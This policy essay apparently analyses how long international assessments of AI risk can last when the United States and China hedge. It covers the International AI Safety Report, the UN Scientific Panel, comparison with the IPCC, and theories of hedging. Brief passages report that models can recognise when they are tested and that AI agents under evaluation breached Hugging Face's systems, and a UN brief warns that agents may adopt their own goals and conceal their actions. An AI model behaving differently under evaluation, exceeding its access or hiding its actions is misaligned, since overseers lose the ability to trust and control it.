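# How durable are international assessments of AI risk when the great powers hedge?

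## What is a shared assessment of AI risk, and what would it mean for one to last?

Since 2023, governments have sponsored joint scientific reports on what advanced artificial intelligence can do and what harm it may cause. The reports are modeled on climate science, where a standing panel of researchers tells governments what the evidence shows. The sponsors hope that rival states can accept one account of the facts while still disagreeing about what to do. Two great powers, the United States and China, build almost all of the leading AI systems, and both have hedged by taking part enough to gain information and influence while avoiding endorsements of the results or commitments of their own. It is unclear how long a shared account can last under those conditions.

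A shared assessment is a published synthesis of the evidence on AI capabilities and risks, written by experts under a mandate from several governments. The experts mostly review existing findings from researchers, companies and public bodies rather than run new experiments. They judge how good the evidence is and set out where specialists agree and disagree. Governments commission the work, set its scope and nominate some of the experts.

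Several other products of AI diplomacy superficially resemble a shared assessment. A declaration is a statement that governments agree to make together. At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the participating states declared that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". Diplomats negotiated that sentence, and its authority comes from the governments that endorsed it. A standard sets out how engineers should do something, such as test or document a system; a joint committee of two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, writes many of those for AI. A treaty binds states in law. A national evaluation is one government's own test of particular models, of the kind that the UK AI Security Institute runs. It can go deeper than a shared assessment because the testers work with the model itself, but other governments may not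 see the results, and those that do have to take them on trust.

A government that dislikes an assessment can dispute it, ignore it or try to change the next one. It can't violate the assessment, because an assessment, unlike a treaty or a product standard, sets no requirements.

The experts also keep findings about risk separate from policy. The latest International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews techniques for managing each danger but makes no specific policy recommendations. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Sponsors are less careful about this separation. At the launch of the Panel's report in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). A government could accept every finding in the report and still reject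 this policy advice.

### The bodies

The International AI Safety Report is the older of the two main assessments. Governments at the Bletchley summit asked for it, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The British technology ministry, DSIT, published an interim version, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

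The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted in August, established the UN Scientific Panel. The Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality, and the United States and China have two each. Members serve in a personal capacity, so the American and Chinese members do not commit their governments to anything. Bengio co-chairs this body too, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

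The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual UN meeting where the Panel presents its findings to governments. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* described it as the first international AI forum with all 193 UN members at the table, but *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports delegations from 163 countries.

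### Why governments want common evidence, and why two of them matter most

Most governments cannot check claims about frontier AI for themselves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that few countries have the experts to judge the strongest models, and that many advanced economies lack them too. The companies that build those models also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Ministries therefore decide what to buy, permit or regulate using company documents, press coverage and whatever friendlier governments share. These sources often conflict. They may also not reflect local conditions, a problem that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) raised in its launch statement. A joint report costs each country less than a study of its own and is harder for opponents to dismiss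 as one state's talking points.

For many countries, a shared assessment may also be the only way to join discussions of AI governance. The Panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the major ones.

The United States and China are in a different position, because most of the technology is on their territory. According to the Panel, in 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China held 15%, and all other countries held 10%. The figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The dataset runs only to early 2025 and covers an estimated 10 to 20% of world capacity, although the researchers believe the overall distribution is broadly representative. They also counted machines by location, so a cluster in Virginia counts as American even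 if a European firm rents it.

Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* uses a different method, based on customs records, and reaches a similar result. It puts the shares of AI computing power since 2022 at 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, including chips that China makes itself. The two estimates are not fully independent, because three of the earlier study's four authors listed Epoch AI as an affiliation. Smuggling also makes China's share less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 would amount to roughly a third of the country's total. China is much closer to the United States in notable AI models than in computing power. In 2025, American institutions released 59 such models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

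Companies answerable to either the American or the Chinese government hold much of the best evidence about the strongest models, and those governments can press for access that a volunteer panel cannot demand. Most safeguards during model development would also need action from one of the two governments. A panel without their support can still read the published research, which is most of what a synthesis uses. So a great power's absence probably weakens the findings less than it lowers the chance that anyone acts on them.

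### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but clear evidence may come too late for them to use it. Both assessments start from this "evidence dilemma".

An assessment can come too late when a model is released openly. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall the copies. If researchers establish six months later that the model helps a novice make a dangerous pathogen, even an excellent finding can't inform the decision to release it.

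Bengio and colleagues also warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. A legislature might, for instance, make a particular safety test a condition of sale, only for every new model to pass it within a year. The UN Panel's formulation omits this risk and emphasizes the danger of acting too late. The difference matters politically because a government that would rather wait can quote the warning about premature rules, while one that wants to act can quote the warning about delay. Neither assessment includes a judgment on which mistake is worse. Evidence alone cannot settle that question, because the answer depends on how much risk a society will bear.

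Part of the lag comes from the speed of AI progress. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows between three- and eightfold in the twelve months between annual reports. Tests also become less informative over time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best models went from 36% correct in 2023 to about 95%, and a test can no longer distinguish between strong models once they all score near the top. Some models have been trained on the answers. Others can recognise when they are being tested, so evaluators can't be sure they would behave the same way in ordinary use.

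Faster publication gets findings to governments while they can still use them, but makes those findings easier to attack if they turn out wrong. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six to seven years over each assessment cycle, while the UN Scientific Panel has to report every year and may add short thematic briefs in between. It issued the first brief on 21 September 2026, about AI agents that, while being evaluated by OpenAI that summer, had breached the systems of the company Hugging Face. According to the Panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief appeared as an advance unedited version, in time for the week when world leaders gather in New York. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing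 countries, points out that such briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and that the IPCC's long cycles leave time for extensive review.

### Four ways to last

With evidence moving this fast, a single report goes stale within a year or so. A shared assessment has to keep going to be of much use, and its durability has four parts:

1. Continuity: the body goes on working and publishing.
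2. Participation: major states stay involved.
3. Integrity: nobody weakens the findings for political reasons.
4. Use: governments draw on the findings when they make decisions.

These can conflict with each other. Oweke describes the basic tension as one between political legitimacy and scientific credibility. Governments trust a body that responds to their priorities, while scientists trust one that can publish findings governments dislike. Too much government involvement damages the science, but if the body is completely isolated from governments, policymakers may see no reason to consult its findings. During the negotiations over the UN Panel, developing countries wanted a light channel for guidance from governments, and the states of the Global North strongly opposed any such channel. Both positions are reasonable, since the first protects participation and the second protects the panel's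 integrity.

A series of assessments can continue without interruption while its findings change. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers less ground than the 2025 edition, which also dealt with bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope because uncertainty is high at the frontier of AI, where careful analysis is especially valuable, and because a narrower report complements the UN Panel's broader one. Neither reason suggests political pressure. But if a powerful government had insisted on the same cuts, the series would still have continued, and someone who only counted editions would not have noticed the change.

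Wide participation can come with limits on what the experts may study. The UN General Assembly adopted the Panel's founding resolution without a vote, so no state went on record against it. The same resolution confines the Panel to the non-military domain, so its members left out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. This limit does not alter the Panel's findings on the questions it does study, so it is not a loss of integrity in the sense above. But it leaves a large gap in an account of AI risk that the great powers are supposed to share.

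Findings can also be published without a great power's support. The 2026 International AI Safety Report lists China, India, France and the United Kingdom among its nominating countries, but not the United States. The list is introductory, and a missing name proves little by itself. Still, the report came out, and its writers kept full discretion over the content.

Whether governments use an assessment is a separate question. The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and presented it in Geneva within the week, to an audience that included more than 60 ministers. The co-chairs then summarised the meeting's recurring themes, which included the AI divide between countries, capacity, human rights and the protection of children. No government had to change anything as a result. In an interview for Kawamori's *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, Ressa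 asked, "will its Member States move?"

Findings may even stay in use after the body that produced them has closed. The General Assembly has not decided whether the UN Panel will continue, leaving the question to a review in the session that opens in September 2027. The Panel's secretariat has also acknowledged that its work depended on contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor. If the Panel lapsed, others could still build on its reports, as the Panel's members built on the International AI Safety Report, which they cite for several points.

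Integrity is the hardest of the four parts to observe from outside. Publication dates show continuity, and membership lists show a good deal about participation. Use takes more work to trace, but it can be found in laws and official papers. But a finding that somebody softened before publication looks like any other cautious sentence, and outsiders can't detect the change unless they know how the draft moved between its authors, reviewers and governments.

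## How are the assessments written, and where can governments intervene?

Governments commission both AI assessments, nominate some of the experts and decide whether the work continues, but they don't approve the text of either. In the IPCC, by contrast, member governments agree the wording of each summary line by line. A government that dislikes a finding about AI has to act less directly, by shaping the mandate and the choice of experts beforehand or by sending comments that the writers are free to reject.

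### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley asked for a report but created no organisation to write it, so the British government took that on. It commissioned Bengio to chair the work, according to its web notice about the project, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). A companion document, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), sets out the working rules, which give the chair the final say over the report's scope, writers and content, including the published wording.

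Planning for the 2026 edition ran from February to July 2025. A team of more than 30 writers produced the text, and Bengio and colleagues describe two rounds of review. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the governments' nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The industry reviewers included the main developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The writers took up comments "where appropriate", so nobody outside the team could insist on a change.

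Governments can intervene mainly through the Expert Advisory Panel. The countries invited to the Bletchley summit, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations nominate its members, and the rules let each government choose whom to nominate. The advisers meet at least twice during each report to comment on drafts. Bengio and colleagues limit their role to "technical feedback only", so an adviser can point out a missing study or a misread statistic but may not ask for a policy. This limit is hard to enforce in practice, because an adviser who wants a finding softened for political reasons can argue that the evidence is thin, which counts as technical feedback and is sometimes true.

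When advisers disagree, the chair and the secretariat first look for consensus. If that fails, the chair decides. The advisers then see a near-final version, and any who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. A government's nominee can therefore dissent publicly without holding up the report. The rules give the writers no equivalent right. Instead, the 2026 edition has a general disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it.

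It is unclear whether the footnote rule still applies. The UK government wrote its dispute procedure for the first report only and said it should review the rules before later ones. The change log on the UK government notice records a new list of advisers in July 2025 but no new procedure. The rules also allow limits on openness about the process for government confidentiality and security classification, so a state could in principle keep some exchanges secret.

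The secretariat probably has more day-to-day contact with the draft than any adviser. Under the 2024 rules, it advises the chair on whom to recruit as writers, collates the advisers' comments, coordinates the edits that follow and suggests how to make the report suitable for policymakers. Nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition work at the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, and the other five work at Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio also has a post. Britain is therefore closer to the drafting than the United States or China. The chair can overrule the secretariat on all important matters, but a chair who depends on it for staff and scheduling has reasons to stay on good terms with it.

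No resolution created the series, so it cannot be ended by a vote, but it also lacks the protection a resolution would give. The 2024 rules set no term and only required the secretariat to explore ways of producing reports beyond that year. The Crown owns the copyright in the 2026 edition, and the contact address belongs to the British technology ministry. If a future British government lost interest, another sponsor would have to take over most of the staff work, although Mila's share of the secretariat would make the handover easier.

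### The UN Scientific Panel

UN member states committed to creating the Panel when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy, in September 2024. They then negotiated the Panel's terms for eight months. Companies, academics and civil society groups could join only two sessions of a couple of hours each, according to *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025).

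The main dispute was over how much control governments should keep. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes a version from May 2025 in which a committee of 20 would have appointed the experts. The UN Secretary-General would have picked ten of the committee's members, and a body called the Plenary on AI would have elected the other ten from member states' nominees. The final resolution contains neither the committee nor the plenary.

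Richer countries opposed the link to governments, which would have carried administrative and governance guidance, Oweke writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article. The developing countries, for which Oweke negotiated, also wanted more say over nominations. Iran took one of the firmest positions, declaring that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States". Oweke's account is a participant's, but public statements are consistent with it. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the EU's speaker said that the bloc had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first. The speaker for the developing countries said that nobody should mistake their "considerable flexibility" for a compromise on core priorities. Both statements are in the United Nations meeting summary *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable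 Representation*.

The developing countries won a right to be heard. The Panel's co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear members' views. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* shows that an earlier draft had allowed for only one report to the Assembly a year. Bengio recalled at a United Nations press briefing that when the co-chairs met the Assembly in June 2026, delegates asked many questions about the AI divide and the concentration of power. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered governments more than the resolution required, writing that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". That offer could restore some of the influence that richer countries had tried to rule out.

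#### Choosing the 40 members

Secretary-General António Guterres ran an open call and recommended a single list of 40 names, giving "due consideration" to candidates whom governments had put forward. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. Guterres described the screening as independent, but three UN bodies carried it out: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). All three also supply staff to the Panel's secretariat, which supports the experts, though this does not show that they chose badly.

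The Assembly then voted on the whole list. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, two against (one of them from the United States) and two abstentions. The members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

#### Writing without published rules

The members first met in March 2026 and released a report on 1 July. They met once in person, for three days in Madrid, and more than 60 times online. Ressa told reporters that the writing took about a month and a half.

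UN staff supported them throughout. Oweke reports that governments had wanted to confine the UN to logistics and had been unwilling to place the secretariat in ODET, but ODET coordinates it anyway. Its staff handle coordination, fundraising and communications, and nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN, including the human rights office and the peacekeeping department. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. As a safeguard, the Panel arranged for these three to answer to it on content and to the university only for administrative purposes. The report describes no similar arrangement for the rapporteurs.

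The founding resolution allows for working groups, outside experts, two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. It does not specify how members settle disagreements, who reviews a draft or how much agreement counts as consensus. Oweke attributes the gap to political expediency, arguing that governments adopted a vague text because they could not agree on detailed principles. At the appointment meeting, Britain's delegate urged the new members to "agree between themselves" how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they decided.

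The members had full discretion over the July report's content, and it reflects a "broad consensus" in which nobody has to endorse every point. As UN experts on mission, each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. But the report contains no equivalent of the Safety Report's footnote rule, and readers can't tell which findings divided the members.

#### Money and expiry

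The UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel's work from existing resources and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. Spain, one of the first report's donors, had also co-led the negotiations on the resolution and offered to host the first in-person meeting. None of that is improper, but it shows how a middle-sized state can become important to a body without a secure budget.

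The Panel's next annual report is due at the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The Assembly session that opens that September "may" then decide whether the Panel continues. Governments will have seen two annual reports before they consider this, and members will know while writing the second that a decision on their future is close. The resolution does not specify what happens if the Assembly decides nothing, and the members' terms run for more than a year after the session begins.

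### How the IPCC differs

The IPCC gives governments a formal part in almost every stage. Its plenary, where all member states have a seat, sets the rules on conflicts of interest, decision-making, and how reports are prepared and approved. Governments help define the questions, comment on drafts and finally approve the summary for policymakers. Scientists write the drafts and remain responsible for the evidence. IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, has a similar structure.

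At an approval session, delegates go through the summary line by line with scientists who wrote it, and must agree on the wording by consensus. The much longer chapters don't go through this negotiation, so readers can find some evidence of political pressure by comparing what the scientists wrote there with what governments accepted in the summary.

Approval also ties governments to the result, because a delegation that has agreed to a sentence will find it awkward to dismiss it later as the work of activists. But approval is part of the reason each IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, and Oweke writes that it has become harder as climate change has grown more politicised.

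The Panel's leaders rejected this model. At the July briefing, Bengio said that truth gets distorted when people mix it with preferences, citing the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. People who had watched that happen advised the Panel to keep the science separate from the policy discussion.

Panel members still negotiate over findings even though governments have no part in the final edit. Ressa described the July report as "the minimum we all agree on" and explained that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and bargaining. This practice could let a few determined members weaken the wording of a finding, whether their doubts were scientific or came from a government or an employer. But Ressa also said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part, and that scientists from every region had reached the same conclusions. Outsiders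 cannot check the co-chairs' account because the Panel has published no drafts or records of its deliberations.

### Where a state can act

| Point | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Yes. Governments at Bletchley asked for the report, and Britain issued the working rules. | Yes. The General Assembly set the terms and excluded military AI. | Yes. The plenary sets the rules, and governments help define the questions. |
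| Funding | Yes. Britain provides most of the named secretariat staff. | Yes. Any state can donate, and three have. | Yes. Governments make voluntary contributions. |
| Nomination | In part. Governments name the advisers, and the chair picks the writers. | Yes. Governments propose candidates, and the Assembly votes on one list. | Yes. Governments propose authors and elect the leadership. |
| Review | Yes, but only through advisers' comments, which the writers can reject. | The resolution provides no stage for it. | Yes. Governments comment on drafts. |
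| Approval | No. | No. | Yes, line by line for the summary. |
| Endorsement | Optional. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. | Optional. Governments can respond at the Global Dialogue. | Largely built into approval. |
| Renewal | No set procedure. It depends on willing sponsors. | Yes. The Assembly can decide in the session that opens in September 2027. | The body has no expiry date. |

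Governments have their strongest powers over both AI assessments well before or well after the drafting. This protects individual sentences, but it also gives a government with a serious objection little to gain from arguing over the text, so it may try to influence the mandate, the membership or the budget instead.

Influence at those points is difficult to prove. At the appointment meeting, China's delegate asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* shows that the Panel had published a brief on that subject by 20 November 2026. But the developing countries had pressed for the same thing throughout the negotiations, and the founding resolution mentions capacity-building several times, so the brief could easily have appeared without China's request.

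### How independent are the experts?

The first public dispute about an individual member came at the appointment vote. Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. The delegate alleged close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, and warned of a potential conflict of interest. The Assembly was voting on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not oppose one expert without opposing the rest. It abstained, and the Assembly approved the full list.

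Disclosure rules should help in a case like this. Candidates for the Panel have to declare their financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members have to keep those declarations current. But the resolution doesn't require the declarations to be published, as it does for donations. Outsiders can't check what the Russian expert declared or how UN officials weighed it.

The same problem arises with industry. Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms, and noted that critics have accused some of those firms of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. The resolution allows at most two members per nationality and two per affiliation, but this doesn't limit the industry's total share, since four people can work for different companies and hold different passports. The July report lists members by country, without their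 employers. Four out of 40 is a small minority, and a panel on frontier AI with nobody from the companies would lack some useful knowledge. Still, protecting the Panel from large technology companies was one of the few aims nearly all governments shared during the negotiations.

A week after the July report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden published a detailed critique, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They argue that the Panel expects people to trust it without giving them the means to check. It named its donors but did not disclose the amounts, the conditions, or the division between money and help in kind. It also published no declarations of members' interests. The researchers do not accuse any member of bad faith, and they write that these gaps are not evidence of capture. The European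 Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of individual declarations, the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee that reviews confidential forms. Following the IPCC's example, the Panel could have kept the declarations private and still shown that somebody independent was reading them.

Tucker and colleagues also criticise the report's content. The Panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, but they think the report plays down the disagreement. It gives more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems. They observe that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the most prominent members, and that the Panel has not explained how it ranked its topics. They also consider the Panel inconsistent for warning that developers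 carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems while relying heavily on figures from developers or groups close to them.

The criticism about disagreement is well founded, since Ressa described a report built around the minimum that everyone accepted. The complaint about evidence is harder to act on, because developers hold much of the data and a panel that refused to use it would have little to report about the newest models. One of the critics' examples, the estimate of how fast the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling, comes from METR, which is a nonprofit research group and not a developer. The critics disclose connections of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the piece, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

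The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came closest to replying to its critics in September, when it announced its first thematic brief. In a note to the announcement, the Panel said that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". This answers one of the critics' questions, whether governments filter the Panel's output as they do the IPCC's summary. It does not explain how members reach agreement, how they choose topics or who examines their interests. The statement also describes practice in a press release, so it carries less weight than a formal rule binding later secretariats.

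The question of donors came up again four days later, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the Panel and funders who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A conflict of interest is a reason to look for bias, but it does not by itself show that anyone changed a finding. The September brief is evidence against bias, since it dealt with a security failure involving OpenAI's agents and warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. A panel anxious to protect its donors' investments would have had little reason to publish that, but one critical brief can't replace published declarations of interest.

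## Why would a major state take part without committing itself?

Governments do not approve the text of either AI assessment, so each government can decide separately how closely to associate itself with the result. The table lists the six main choices in order of how far each commits a government.

| Form of participation | What the government does | What it commits itself to |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | Sends nobody and offers no comments | Nothing |
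| Working-level attendance | Sends officials to meetings | Some staff time |
| Nominating an expert | Proposes a scientist as a member or adviser | Some support for the process, but none for its conclusions |
| Signing a declaration | Agrees to a short text that diplomats negotiated | Wording that its own diplomats helped to choose |
| Endorsing the findings | Publicly backs a report by independent experts | Wording that it did not control |
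| Acting on the findings | Changes a law, a budget or a testing programme because of them | A policy that may be costly to reverse |

Signing a declaration commits a government less than endorsing an expert report, because its diplomats can negotiate every sentence of the declaration, while other people choose the report's wording. States don't have to move through these levels of commitment in order. A government could sign a summit declaration without nominating an expert, or copy a safety test from a report it refuses to endorse. An expert's nationality also doesn't reliably indicate their government's position. The UN Scientific Panel has two American members, although the United States voted against the list that included them.

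Hedged participation covers the middle of the scale, from attending meetings to signing a generally worded declaration. Wait-and-see participation is a form of hedging in which the state puts off deciding whether to commit until it knows more about the technology, its rivals or the forum. In any single year, an observer can't tell a waiting state from one that has settled on hedging, because both do the same things.

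Attendance alone can change what officials believe. In *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) concluded from a multiyear research programme that the process of an assessment usually matters more than the report. Scientists and officials debate the evidence before and after publication, and those debates can change how people think and act. A state that never endorses a report may still end up with civil servants who accept much of it.

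### Does the theory of hedging fit great powers?

International relations scholars borrowed the idea of hedging from fields such as finance to describe smaller states caught between rivals. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) recount that the early studies mostly concerned Southeast Asian responses to the rise of China. Such a state could balance, by siding with one power against another, or bandwagon, by siding with a rising or threatening power in the hope of profit or safety. Kuik's *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement* describes hedging as a third option, a form of insurance that states seek when the stakes and the uncertainty are both high. A hedging state signals that it is not taking sides, spreads its economic and security ties across several partners, and adopts measures that offset each other, such as deferring to a power on some matters while defying it on others.

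This theory needs some adjustment to fit the United States or China, since they are the powers that other states hedge between. Kuik (2026), in *Theorizing Hedging*, calls hedging the most common behaviour of states that are not great powers. Simón and Figiaconi observe that scholars have paid little attention even to how great powers respond when others hedge. The insurance logic still applies to an AI assessment, but the neutrality does not, because a great power already knows which side it is on. It is unsure whether the assessment will ever matter, and whether it will regret staying out or signing up.

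Research on international institutions deals with powerful states more directly. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) describes how states that dislike an institution and cannot change it from within may move the issue to an existing forum with more favourable rules or create a new forum to compete with the old one. Part of this behaviour is also called "forum shopping". States can also withdraw some of their support without leaving, which comes close to hedged participation. But Morse and Keohane use "contested multilateralism" only for conflict between institutions, so sitting silently through one panel's meetings does not by itself count.

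### Reasons to take part

A major state may take part to learn about its rivals. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that the great powers cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or commitments. An assessment won't reveal secret models, but the discussions can show which dangers the other side's scientists take seriously and which topics its officials avoid. Clark and colleagues summarise a long-standing view among international relations scholars that national policymakers distrust information from abroad because they suspect other governments of using it to manipulate them. A government that thinks this way has more reason to watch how others produce the findings, even though it has less reason to accept them.

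A state may also want to influence a text that could later support rules. Morse and Keohane describe a dispute over patents and other intellectual property in the 1980s. American companies wanted stronger protection abroad, but developing countries blocked it at the World Intellectual Property Organization, where each country had one vote. The United States and its allies then took the issue to the world trade talks. Developing countries expected those talks to deal mainly with counterfeit goods, but the 1994 agreement set minimum standards for every member of the World Trade Organization and created a formal procedure for enforcing them.

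The developing countries took part in the talks and still misjudged where they were heading, so attendance gives limited protection. The trade agreement was also a treaty, backed by the threat of exclusion from lower tariffs, and no AI assessment has similar backing. Still, the precedent suggests why a cautious government would keep a representative in the talks while a text looks harmless. A commentary in War on the Rocks similarly urges Washington to shape multilateral frameworks on AI rather than reject them all as restrictions on its sovereignty.

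Reputation is a further motive. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes a 2019 prediction by the researcher Dafoe that international organisations would let participants "signal sincere commitment" to beneficial AI. It also finds that only a few states take an active and continuous part in the main collaborations, so regular attendance may be enough to make a government look responsible. But attendance is a weak signal because it requires little of a government. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that challenging an institution shows resolve only because the challengers must sacrifice something to do it. By the same reasoning, endorsing an awkward finding would be stronger evidence of a government's intentions than years of attendance. Hedging works as a reputational strategy mainly with audiences that do not distinguish between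 attending and endorsing.

### Reasons to stop short

When the future is uncertain, a government may value the freedom to decide later. Tran calls this option value and illustrates it with South Korea, a core American ally that sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024. After the United States restricted exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories with American equipment. The waivers let the companies delay investments that would be hard to undo. But the waivers depended on American goodwill, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them.

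An endorsement is much easier to reverse than an investment in a chip factory, because a new minister can disown it. But courts, opposition parties and foreign negotiators can keep quoting it against the government after the government has changed its mind. Waiting is also risky, because other states may settle the questions in the meantime. Korolev (2025), in *When Hedging Fails*, finds that hedging ultimately harmed some of the states that tried it, although researchers have often treated it as the best policy for small and middle powers.

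Great powers have a particular reason to hold back, since most of the companies that new rules would restrict are theirs. Governments also pay close attention to such consequences in trade disputes. Davis (2009), in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, describes lobby groups and governments choosing the venue whose rules favour them. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, writes that states consider the precedent a ruling would set, and that some would prefer not to set one.

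A scientific finding can be used to justify later policy even though it requires none. For example, a legislator who wanted to license open model releases would first cite the finding that nobody can recall a model once it is openly released. A government that opposes licensing therefore has a motive to dispute that finding, even when its own scientists accept it. Agreement on the evidence is harder to reach when everyone can see which policy it would support.

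### What a great power's endorsement is worth

Other states lose something when a great power holds back. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied how scientific information reaches decision makers in fields such as water management and fisheries. They found that the information must be sufficiently salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. It is salient if it bears on a choice the user faces, credible if the user considers it scientifically sound, and legitimate if the user thinks the process was fair and took different interests into account. The intended users of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, largely ignored it because it addressed questions that did not interest them.

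Each audience makes these judgements for itself. People can often do little to check the science, so they look at who took part and what others already believe. A great power could therefore make a report more persuasive in third countries by endorsing it, or less persuasive by conspicuously refusing to. Cash and colleagues also observe that opponents of an assessment's implications tend to emphasise its uncertainties. A state that has stayed in the process may know better than an outsider where those uncertainties are.

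The sponsors can try to win over a hedging state by giving it more say, but involving decision makers can make the science look politically biased, a tension that Cash and colleagues found and Oweke also saw at the UN. A concession that satisfies the United States or China might reduce trust in the report elsewhere.

*Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* disputes the whole framework. Drawing on more than seventy interviews with policymakers in urban water management, it argues that the three attributes mostly reflect how scientists see the problem, and that policymakers care more about whether advice is applicable, comprehensive, timely and accessible. City water management is very different from foreign policy, but the emphasis on timing suits AI, where a finding can be out of date within months.

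A hedging state's bargaining power also depends on whether it has alternatives. Morse and Keohane show this with the UN Security Council's sanctions against people it linked to al-Qaida. For years, some European governments complained that people on the sanctions list had no fair way to challenge their listing, and the Council made only minor changes. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation implementing the sanctions, which threatened their enforcement in 27 countries. The next year the Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal, and it later strengthened the role. The United States and China can both test AI models at home and promote other forums, so they have more bargaining power than a country that relies on the shared assessment for its information.

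### An invented example

A small calculation, with invented numbers and arbitrary units, shows how these motives can make hedging the least burdensome choice. Let p be the chance that the assessment becomes the basis for rules on AI.

- Staying out costs 8p. The state pays nothing unless rules arrive, but then has to live with rules based on evidence it had no part in shaping.
- Attending without endorsing costs 1 + 3p. The state pays 1 for its staff and for the standing that its presence gives the forum. It loses 3 if rules arrive, since it had some influence.
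- Endorsing costs 2 + p. The state gives up more freedom at the start but has the most influence over any rules.

| p | Stay out | Attend | Endorse | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 | Stay out |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | Attend |
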